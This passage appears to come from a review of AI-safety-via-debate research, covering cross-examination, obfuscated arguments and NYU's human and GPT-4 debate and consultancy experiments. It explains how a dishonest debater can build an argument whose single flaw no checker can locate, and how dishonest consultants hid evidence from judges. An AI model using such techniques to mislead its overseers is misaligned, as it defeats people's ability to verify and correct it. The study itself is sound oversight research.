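In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air below the waterline or only to the ice. There are three possible replies:

- If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because more ice under water does not mean more displacement in total.
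- If the copy says the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air does not sink but escapes.
- If the copy avoids the question, the honest debater rephrases it and, if necessary, shows the judge the evasive reply.

If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

Because people, unlike AI systems, cannot be copied, the team devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets a surprising answer may take the debate back to the earlier point, where the opponent commits to an answer and the debate continues. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. In the other, debaters play in teams of two. A partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the same question, and the opposing partner tries to tell the two answers apart. If the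 opposing partner succeeds, the team that gave the inconsistent answers loses. A reader of the first report pointed out that a team that expects to lose should always issue this challenge, because even a blind guess wins half the time. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version. They wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no figures comparing debates with and without it.

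### From PSPACE to NEXP

In the complexity analogy, debate with a fast judge can settle the questions in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, too long for anyone to read. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

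Suppose a dishonest debater misstates the final result of a computation of 2ⁿ steps. If the computer's memory is small enough to write down, the honest debater can ask what it contained halfway through and challenge the half with the error. Splitting the computation this way n times leaves a single step for the judge to check, as in the game of counting primes.

The method fails if the memory is too large to write down. The dishonest debater can then describe the halfway state only loosely, and a huge number of exact states may fit the description. Some are consistent with the first half of the computation and others with the second, but none with both. Whichever half the honest debater attacks, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant a state that makes that half correct.

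With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask for a single bit of the memory at any point in the computation. Copies of the liar from the start of the debate answer, so they do not know which half is now in dispute. If they all answer from one fixed version of the computation, the liar has in effect committed to the whole record without writing it down, and the honest debater can trace the error as before. If they answer inconsistently, the honest debater asks for the same bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction. Each step involves only a few bits, so the judge still has little to check. Detectives do something similar when they question suspects separately. By a classic theorem, a fast program that can question two all-powerful witnesses who cannot communicate can solve exactly the problems in NEXP.

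The argument assumes that the honest debater can predict the opponent's answers, which Barnes and colleagues expected because the debaters are copies of one model. A reader objected that identical people racing to solve different puzzles would know little about each other's puzzle. The reply was that the debaters could also share their internal calculations, like two heads on one body, although such details were uncertain. The proof's assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power caused more serious trouble.

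### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes once played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. If friction is ignored, the distances must be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to suggest that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. A judge might have preferred the argument about perpetual motion, but debate was meant to spare judges from weighing two large arguments in a field they do not understand.

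The 2018 game of counting primes has the same problem if the honest debater no longer knows which half of the range contains the miscount. Suppose both debaters know the total but can otherwise count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate over longer ones. The dishonest debater overstates the total by 8 and, at each split, spreads the error evenly over the two halves. The honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, and either choice leaves about half of the error in the unchallenged half. After ten splits, the expected error in the disputed claim is below 0.01, so the claim is almost certainly correct and the dishonest debater wins.

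Barnes and Christiano call such cases obfuscated arguments. The conclusion is false, and both debaters know it. The argument is invalid because a few of its steps are flawed, but it is too long to search for the flaws, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They show with formal logic how to construct such an argument. A dishonest debater who wants to defend a false statement, F, chooses a statement A that is, as far as anyone knows, about 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and "A implies F". An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. Because F is false, "A implies F" is false if A is true; otherwise, A itself is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but nobody knows which.

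The debater then supports each claim with two more. To defend A, they choose another 50% statement, B, and claim "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". To defend "A implies F", they do the same with a statement C. That makes four claims, and again exactly one is false. With ⇒ for "implies", the possibilities are:

| | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
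| A true, C true | true | true | false | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | false |
| A false, B true | false | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | false | true | true |

The roundabout form keeps the number of flaws at one. If the debater had defended A with B and "B implies A", a false B would have added a second flaw when A was true.

Each further level of the argument doubles the number of claims, but only one is false. At depth d there are 2ᵈ claims, or 1,024 at depth 10. A judge who checks 20 at random finds the flaw about 2% of the time, and would need to check 512 for an even chance. An honest debater who has to guess at every fork reaches the flaw once in 1,024 attempts on average. Because almost every claim is correct, a judge who checks only a few can rarely distinguish this argument from a sound one of the same size. The dishonest debater can also say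 that a sound argument contains a mistake nobody can locate.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. If the question is whether it has any prime factors besides itself, the honest debater can present such a test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who always knew which one to challenge could find a factor by splitting the range about a thousand times. This kind of encryption is secure because finding a factor is so difficult.

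They admit that this example would probably not make a real debate fail. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of the number, so the opponent's failure to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. Barnes told Filan that the proof is also fairly short, and judges could learn to distrust arguments that rely on problems known to be intractable.

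Physics worried Barnes and Christiano more, because an obfuscated argument about physics need not look unusual. They believed they could construct one for every physics question they had studied. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and if it is false but the judge accepts it, it should support the wrong answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false claims to make the wrong answer easy to defend. Barnes and Christiano wrote such arguments about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaw without going through every claim.

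The honest arguments were not obviously simpler. The researchers partly wrote out two of them, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, judges often had to be at least 99% confident. Even if each step is 99% likely to be right, an argument with 60 independent steps has about a 55% chance of containing no error.

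### Back to MA

A judge who sees only a short path through an argument can use it to assess the whole argument only if the opponent can find the flaws. Otherwise, the judge has to check so much of the argument that a random search would find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing resources.

In the complexity analogy, limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems that debate can solve from NEXP to MA (Merlin-Arthur). In MA, Merlin writes out a complete proof of manageable length, and Arthur checks it with a fast program that may flip coins and occasionally err. Apart from the coin flips and rare errors, MA is the same as NP, the class to which the 2018 paper had compared the rating of finished answers, so debate loses almost all of its theoretical advantage over rating.

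One reader suggested that both debaters first write out their whole arguments, then quote unsupported passages from each other's. The reply was that this would work, and was close to how debate might run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Debate could still be useful within that limit. A model trained to imitate a human judge could check many more steps than a person can, so debate might verify arguments that are too long for people to check but short compared with the computation used in training.

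An argument is also safer if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong, because a random check is then likely to find one of the errors. Later protocols, including prover-estimator debate, rely on this kind of robustness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) still calls obfuscated arguments "a major obstacle" for earlier research on debate.

Barnes and Christiano expected many important decisions to lack an argument that is short or robust enough. Experts are often rightly 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. When a reader proposed holding a debate about whether an argument is suspiciously obfuscated, the reply was that this was the obvious next step but might fail for the same reason. A physicist may feel, from solving many similar problems, that one approach will get messy and another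 will stay clean, but have no way to prove this to a judge.

### Few debaters and no accuracy figures

Neither report on the physics debates gives the judges' accuracy or the number of debates and judges, so readers can't tell how far the judges fell short of 90% or how much each new rule helped. Barnes and Christiano name four people who took part in many debates and four contractors who took part in experiments. Largely the same people wrote the rules, debated under them and decided what had gone wrong. This is a good way to discover tricks, because a single dishonest win can reveal one, but a poor way to measure how often a trick works.

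In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited people skilled at "argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The questions were harder physics puzzles and some probability problems, and screened judges from Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to judge the final round. Barnes also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months. This would have been a fairer test of the rules because both sides would have had strong players, but the December 2020 report gives no win rates from it.

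Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" and that the team had not firmly established that people can use obfuscated arguments in this way. The team had written some and judged by eye that the method would probably work in general with practice. One reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the flaws. The answer was "Not systematically", with the remark that AI models might be capable of this strategy even if people are not naturally good at it. The evidence therefore shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still lists as an open question whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice as predicted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes ways of avoiding them as an area of active research.

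The physics debates shifted researchers' main worry from the judge to the honest debater. Irving and Askell had feared that judges would cling to their biases. But when an argument is obfuscated, the honest debater cannot say where the mistake is, so even a perfectly fair judge has no good reason to side with them. The debates did little to test for bias, however, because they covered topics such as icebergs, on which few people have beliefs they are attached to. One reader objected that people who disagree about religion or politics would never agree on each step of an argument, because their mistaken beliefs support one another. Barnes acknowledged to Filan that the team had basically assumed that judges would follow their instructions, although a debater might persuade them not to, for instance by threatening them.

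Barnes and Christiano turned to knowledge that models acquire from patterns in data and that no step-by-step argument captures. One idea, called learning the prior, is to have people assess the general rules a model draws from its data, and then to apply the rules they find reasonable to new cases. Barnes and Christiano thought machine learning experiments or theoretical research would probably suit this work better than experiments with people. By April 2021, Barnes was no longer working on debate.

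Irving continued to work towards debate at DeepMind. In a 2022 interview with Filan, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that researchers had not resolved many of the major uncertainties about the method. Irving had changed position on one point since the original proposal, and now thought that the human judge "needs to talk" during the debate, to ask questions and reveal misunderstandings before it is too late to correct them.

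## New York University's timed judging experiments, 2022

In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish, Samuel Bowman and their colleagues at New York University brought back the baselines that OpenAI's team had given up. They compared people who read arguments for both answers with people who answered the same kind of question without arguments. The arguments did not help in either study.

In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) explained that the group wanted to get reliable answers to hard questions about a text of about 5,000 words from people who never spent the roughly 20 minutes needed to read it. Their lack of time stood in for a lack of expertise. People who had read the text wrote the arguments, because language models at the time handled long texts poorly.

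### Questions that skimming does not answer

Both studies used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that Wen and colleagues also used later. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test how well language models understand long texts. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, who read each passage in full and wrote ten four-choice questions about it. Most of the passages are science fiction stories.

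Two groups of people then answered each question. The first group, of three or five people, read the whole passage without a time limit, and their majority vote determined the correct answer. The second group, of five people, had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and then five seconds to choose an answer. If most of the second group got a question wrong, Pang and colleagues classed it as hard and paid its writer a bonus. About half of the 6,737 questions are hard by this definition. New readers with unlimited time, voting in threes, agreed with the answer key on 93.5% of a sample of all questions and on 89.1% of the hard ones. Careful readers can therefore usually find the answer in the text, even for hard questions.

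### Ninety seconds and two arguments

For the first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) cut each question down to the correct answer and one wrong answer. Either most of the hurried readers had chosen that wrong answer, or careful readers had named it the most tempting of the wrong answers, or both.

Fourteen professional writers, selected from 112 applicants, argued for the answers assigned to them. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets (quotes of up to 250 characters from the passage). Writers earned 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a correct answer and 50 cents for each they persuaded of a wrong one, so they had a good reason to try when arguing for wrong answers. The published collection holds 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers,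 about 112 passages.

The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Then they started a timer and had 90 seconds with the whole passage and whatever else their condition provided:

- the passage alone;
- the passage and the snippets for both answers;
- the passage, the snippets and both arguments.

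Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and nobody saw the same question twice. A correct answer earned 40 cents. Judges' accuracy depended partly on how the wrong answer had been chosen:

| Wrong answer | Passage | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled hurried readers and most tempting to careful ones | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
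| Fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Most tempting to careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions are in the first row of the table. Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. When judges also had the arguments, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower than with snippets alone. Despite this drop, Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect.

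The judges may hardly have read the arguments. The median judge took 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 seconds with the snippets, and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. The arguments added only three seconds, though two of them can total 1,000 characters, or about 170 words. Judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the passage to read them. Of 91 judges surveyed, 51 said they had used the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them as too misleading. These two groups were about equally accurate, but judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not.

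Giving judges more time would probably not have changed the results much. In pilot rounds with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy barely differed, and the extra time helped most when judges had only the passage.

The length of the arguments and the number of snippets in them did influence judges. For every ten additional words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and for every additional snippet 4.2 points more likely. Arguments for correct and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so judges who favoured the longer one were relying on a cue unrelated to which answer was correct. The effect is small but regular, so a debater trained to win could learn to exploit it.

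### Adding a reply

Each writer in the first study worked alone, so the arguments did not respond to each other, and judges had to find the objections to false claims themselves. For the second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments.

One question was about an alien ship carrying off its human passengers. The correct answer was that the ship mainly wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The dishonest side argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The honest side replied that the story mentions no bounty hunters, and a judge could have settled the question by searching the story for the word "bounty". The dishonest side then called the honest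 argument deceptive because it left out the masters' ill intent.

The group also chose its judges more carefully. It hired 32 freelancers, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had five minutes for each judgment, far more than most had needed in the pilot. They judged each question twice, first with the original arguments and then with the rebuttals added. In the comparison condition, they had the passage and the snippets but no arguments.

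Judges answered on a seven-point slider, and leaving it in the middle meant abstaining. At first, abstaining earned 15 cents, while a fully confident answer gained 60 cents if right and lost 60 if wrong, so judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure. They were more confident than expected. Some told the researchers they disliked appearing indecisive, or had thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded better. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining was the better choice for anyone less than 75% sure.

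| | Simple scheme, no arguments | Simple scheme, arguments | Abstaining encouraged, no arguments | Abstaining encouraged, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment: correct | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.3% | 60.6% |
| First judgment: wrong | 17.1% | 20.4% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| First judgment: abstained | 8.0% | 6.8% | 23.0% | 26.1% |
| Second judgment: correct | 74.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Second judgment: wrong | 17.5% | 20.7% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
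| Second judgment: abstained | 7.7% | 7.1% | 19.6% | 22.0% |

Under the simple scheme, judges who read the arguments were right slightly less often and wrong slightly more often, and the rebuttals did not help them. Excluding abstentions, 78.1% of their first judgments were correct, compared with 81.4% without arguments. When abstaining paid more, the figures were almost the same, at 82.0% with arguments and 82.2% without. None of these differences was statistically significant.

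Encouraging judges to abstain reduced wrong first judgments with arguments from 20.4% to 13.3%, but it also reduced correct ones from 72.8% to 60.6%. The new payments alone may not explain the change, because they came later in the study, when judges had more practice, and were accompanied by a reminder that abstaining was far better than a wrong answer.

Poor writing does not obviously explain the result. Members of the group read four of the passages and rated, on a scale of 1 to 10, how close each argument came to the best one they could think of. Every type of argument averaged above 7. They also found that 90% of the rebuttals on the correct side, and 85% on the wrong side, clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer. But the raters noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to real disagreement. Both answers to these questions could be defended,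 and one was merely better or more complete, so an honest debater had no lie to expose.

### A weak need for the debaters

The task does well on the criteria in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The experimenters knew the correct answers, the wrong ones were tempting, and judges could check quotes against the story. Because the arguments were written, judges could not be influenced by hesitation or tone of voice. The first study had plenty of questions and judges, but the second had only 16 judges and could easily have missed a benefit of a few points. Neither study set out to test a known bias, and questions about science fiction are very different from the questions people would want an AI to help with.

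The task falls short mainly on the requirement that debaters know more than the judge. The writers had read the story, but the judge had it on the screen. With 90 seconds and no help, judges chose correctly 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could treat the arguments as optional, and some did. Someone overseeing an AI system that knows far more than they do would not have this choice. The answers to some questions may also have been too easy to prove. Careful readers thought that almost a fifth of the hard questions in QuALITY needed only a sentence or two of context, which a debater could quote.

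The format left out most of what is supposed to make debate work. Judges could not ask questions, so writers could not find out when a judge had misread something. The honest side lost OpenAI's early debate about P and BPP because of the same problem. Writers never had to defend their original arguments, and nobody answered the rebuttals. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, suggest that this made lying less risky. If a debate can always go on for another round, a debater has to expect the opponent to attack any false claim.

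An experiment by the AI company Anthropic, also led by Bowman, suggests that lack of time was not the only problem. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer QuALITY questions with the story in view. They got 48.6% right alone and 76.8% when they could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. The model alone got at most 66.9%. One participant's most reliable method was to ask the model a question and then ask for a quote containing the answer. The scores are not comparable with Parrish's, because each question had all four answers, so guessing would give 25%. The model was also meant to be helpful, whereas half of the arguments by Parrish's writers were for wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues based their results on four people and excluded a fifth, who got 89% right without help.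 Even so, the experiment shows that people under time pressure can benefit from an unreliable adviser if they can question it.

Parrish and her colleagues called the first study a case study and "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. Bowman described it as "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. Replying to his post, Paul Christiano strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, and said that it would be significant news about debate or human reasoning if they could not. Beth Barnes was less hopeful about questions of this type. In her trials with a short story, debaters often could not say why they thought a passage implied something, because their impression came from its style and choice of words. Evidence might also be spread over ten quotes that each prove little, and the honest debater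 would then have to persuade the judge that together they are enough.

After the second study, the group went further and concluded that debate does not help with reading comprehension questions and may be harmful when judges have little reason to abstain. The warning about harm rests on a difference of two or three points that was not statistically significant. The broader conclusion also goes beyond what the group had tested, which was fixed texts with a single rebuttal. Bowman was more careful in his own summary, saying that he remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with limited time and discussion.

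### Quotes without arguments

The most useful feature of the first study was its middle condition, in which judges saw the passage and the snippets but not the arguments. Judges who had everything were 1 to 5 points more accurate than judges who had only the passage, but the snippets accounted for all of the gain. Without the middle condition, Parrish and colleagues could have reported a small success for debate.

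Earlier work had suggested that quotes alone can give people much of the information they need to answer questions about a text. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) had programs compete to pick the sentences of a text that best supported each possible answer. People then answered from those sentences alone. On one set of English exam questions, they were right up to 73.2% of the time after seeing about a fifth of the text, compared with 82.3% for people who read all of it and 52.5% for people who read none.

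Competition between the programs may not have mattered much either. When a person picked the sentences without arguing for any answer, readers of the same exam questions were right 73.5% of the time. An experimenter therefore has to rule out two simpler explanations before crediting debate with a gain. One is that judges benefited from the quotes and not the arguments, which can be tested by showing judges the debaters' quotes alone. The other is that a neutral assistant would have found equally good quotes, which can be tested by having someone with no side to defend select them. Both comparisons matter more when the judge cannot see the passage, as in the university's live debates of 2023, because the quotes are then the only part of the story that the judge can trust.

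## New York University's debates over hidden stories, 2023

In 2023, Michael and colleagues in the New York University group ran debates in which only the debaters could read the story. They again used hard QuALITY questions, each with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw the debaters' arguments and the short quotes they chose to reveal. Unlike in 2022, judges could not skim the story. General knowledge didn't help much either, because the stories were fiction. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

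Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Between February and August 2023, they completed 413 sessions.

### How a debate ran

The judge first stated how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and the judge and debaters took turns from there. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The software highlighted verified quotes in yellow, so the judge knew they matched the story word for word. Debaters could also retell or retype passages, but the judge could not check those against the story.

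On each turn, the judge could ask questions, demand evidence and revise the probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge also decided when to end the debate. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw a round's statements only after both debaters had submitted them.

The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who stops at 50% scores −1, apart from the penalty for length. A judge who is 95% sure scores −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong.

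Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting their actual confidence. A judge who is 70% sure can expect a score of −0.88 if they say so, but −1.35 if they claim to be 95% sure. The length penalty is small enough that, for a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worthwhile if it is likely to raise that to 92%.

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally assigned to that debater's answer. Debaters lost no points for long debates, since a length penalty would have given a losing debater a reason to lose quickly. Everyone earned an hourly wage regardless of score and competed only for places on leaderboards.

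### One adviser instead of two debaters

A judge who starts at 50% will probably do better after hearing from people who have read the story, so Michael and colleagues needed to find out what the second debater adds. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single adviser, the consultant, who was assigned the correct or wrong answer at random. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was correct, so a consultant who refused to answer questions would look dishonest. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the maximum amount of text per round was the same in both formats.

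Consultancy stands in for training on human ratings. In both, a person judges a single adviser who knows more than they do and gains by sounding truthful. Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst case because the dishonest consultant sets out to deceive, whereas a model trained on ratings may come to mislead people unintentionally.

The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which keeps the comparison with debate fair. A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time in either condition, and so is a judge who always believes the consultant. A real AI model may well be right more than half the time, so judges' accuracy in consultancy does not predict how often people would be right when using such a model. A later variant, open consultancy, lets the consultant choose which answer to defend.

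### Results

Michael and colleagues ran both conditions with human arguers and with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. All the judges were human.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
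| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The main result is that judges were right ten percentage points more often in human debates than in human consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04), just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Judges reached 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in a smaller number of consultancies. One more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. The data are consistent with an advantage for debate of between about zero and 21 points.

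The calculation also treats the sessions as independent, although the same people judged many of them and some questions came up more than once. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the p-value rose to 0.0487. They also introduced consultancy only in June, after months of debates, and some participants had changed by then. Judges of consultancies had more experience with this kind of question but less with consultancy itself, so the late start could have biased the comparison in either direction.

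Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. But two debaters together wrote more per round than one consultant, so judges of debates had only about 11% less text to read, going by the averages. The difference in evidence was larger, with debaters revealing 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, while a consultant has to support everything with quotes.

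Judges were also better calibrated in human debate. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident judges are and how often they are right. If judges who say 80% are right 70% of the time, the gap for those verdicts is 0.10. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

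The group wanted judges to keep their confidence near 50% unless a debater had fully made the case, because a confident mistake can do much more harm than an unresolved debate. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, said that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions after several months of intensive effort.

A judge who entered 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1, and only the judges of human debates beat that on average. In the other conditions, judges were right about three-quarters of the time or more, but they lost more points through confident errors and extra rounds than they gained.

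Flawed questions caused some of the errors. One question asked for the specialities of two doctors, and neither of the answers offered was right. After each session, debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. Michael and colleagues used these ratings to estimate that even a judge who knew the story could reach only about 92.5% accuracy.

### One question, four ways

Michael and colleagues published transcripts for the same question in all four conditions. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The question is whether he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own scheme. The second answer is correct.

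In the human debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge leaned towards the wrong answer at first. The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and pointed out that all of the opponent's evidence came from before that scene. The dishonest debater had no reply, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

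In the human consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer with the same quote. The judge asked what evidence someone might offer for the other side, and then asked for the opening and the end of the story. The consultant admitted that the Cubans were arrested but never mentioned the car. After eleven turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that "evidence could be being hidden here."

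The two AI debaters repeated the same two quotes round after round, until the judge called the debate circular and ended it, 65% sure of the correct answer. In the AI consultancy, the consultant happened to be honest, and the judge ended 99% sure of the correct answer.

Michael and colleagues chose this question because it shows the contrast well, but judges did sometimes defeat a dishonest consultant through persistent questioning. In another story, people can have their bodies altered to live on other planets, and the consultant claimed that the main benefit was superhuman powers. The judge kept asking for the text between two passages the consultant had quoted. The missing text contained part of the correct answer, a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by undergoing the change. Michael and colleagues say such successes were not typical.

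### Why judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of the wrong verdicts in the human sessions, often several for one verdict. In 13 of the 25 wrongly judged consultancies (52%), the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 11 of the 24 wrongly judged debates (46%), the honest debater had failed to use an important argument or quote.

Judges also made many mistakes. In 38% of the debates they decided wrongly, they missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. In a third of them, the judge ended the debate after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring one more round would prevent this.

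The original proposal requires judges to rule against any debater caught in a lie. The group did not give judges this rule, because honest debaters also make mistakes, but judges usually followed it anyway. As a result, honest debaters lost a few debates in which they had misread the story or, at least once, lied on purpose because they thought it would help.

From these errors, Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilful debaters should make debate more accurate, since honest ones would find the quotes they had missed, while more skilful consultants would hide evidence better. But they examined only wrong verdicts, so they probably missed debates in which a dishonest debater overlooked a lie that would have won. They acknowledge that some of the 84% accuracy may be due to such oversights. To find such lies, a researcher would have to invent them and guess whether the judge would have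 believed them.

### Does debate improve as debaters do?

The comparison between people and GPT-4 seems to support the same conclusion. When people argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If this pattern continued as AI systems became better at arguing, debate would become more useful just as ratings became less trustworthy.

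There is too little data to establish this. Neither change is statistically significant, and even their sum of 12 points has a margin of error of about 16 points.

GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text from the story per round as the students did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for the students. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, and it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant was dishonest and 74% of the time when it was honest. With dishonest human consultants, they were right 60% of the time. Participants learned to ask the AI for a summary of the whole story or for the case against its own answer, and its replies often revealed that it was lying. The better results in AI consultancy may therefore be due mainly to GPT-4's poor lying.

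A proper test would vary the skill of one kind of debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this with AI debaters and an AI judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They found that the judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, but fell as consultants did. The fall may be partly due to the judge, which accepted its consultant's answer about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk on this research.

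### Skilled judges or lucky ones

Irving and Askell asked in 2019 whether experimenters can tell good judges from bad ones. In the 2023 human debates, every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. The best two, both members of the research team, judged 36 debates between them and made no mistakes.

Luck could explain some of this. With 154 debates and up to 19 judges, the average judge decided about eight. If all judges had the same 84% chance of being right, about a quarter of them would get eight out of eight, and perfect records would be even more common among those who judged fewer. The two best records are harder to attribute to luck, because the chance that two such judges get 36 debates right in a row is about 1 in 500. But those two were singled out after the results were known, and it is less surprising that some pair among 19 judges did so well.

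Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates differences between judges from chance. Converted into percentages, its estimates imply that about two-thirds of judges have a true accuracy between 79% and 90% in human debates, between 60% and 86% in human consultancies, and between 52% and 97% in AI consultancies. They give no margins of error for these differences, and with so few judges the margins must be wide. Still, the estimates suggest that judges differ in skill, and that the choice of judge matters less when an opponent can expose what the other side conceals.

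Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern among 21 human judges, whose accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy. The difference came from the consultancies with a dishonest consultant, where some judges did far better than others. Khan and colleagues had selected these judges from 30 candidates by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers.

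Michael and colleagues do not report testing their ranking of judges on a new set of debates, so the ranking does not establish stable skill. The two judges with perfect records in human debates did comparatively worse in the other three conditions. Even if they are skilled at judging human debates, that skill may not extend to questioning a single adviser.

### The limits of a hidden story

All of these results come from tasks in which the judge lacked information but could reason as well as the debaters. Anyone given the story could have read it in about half an hour and answered the question alone, whereas a layperson given a chemistry paper might still not understand it. *nyu code debates update postmortem* describes a later attempt by the university's researchers to create a gap in understanding by having people who could not program judge answers about code.

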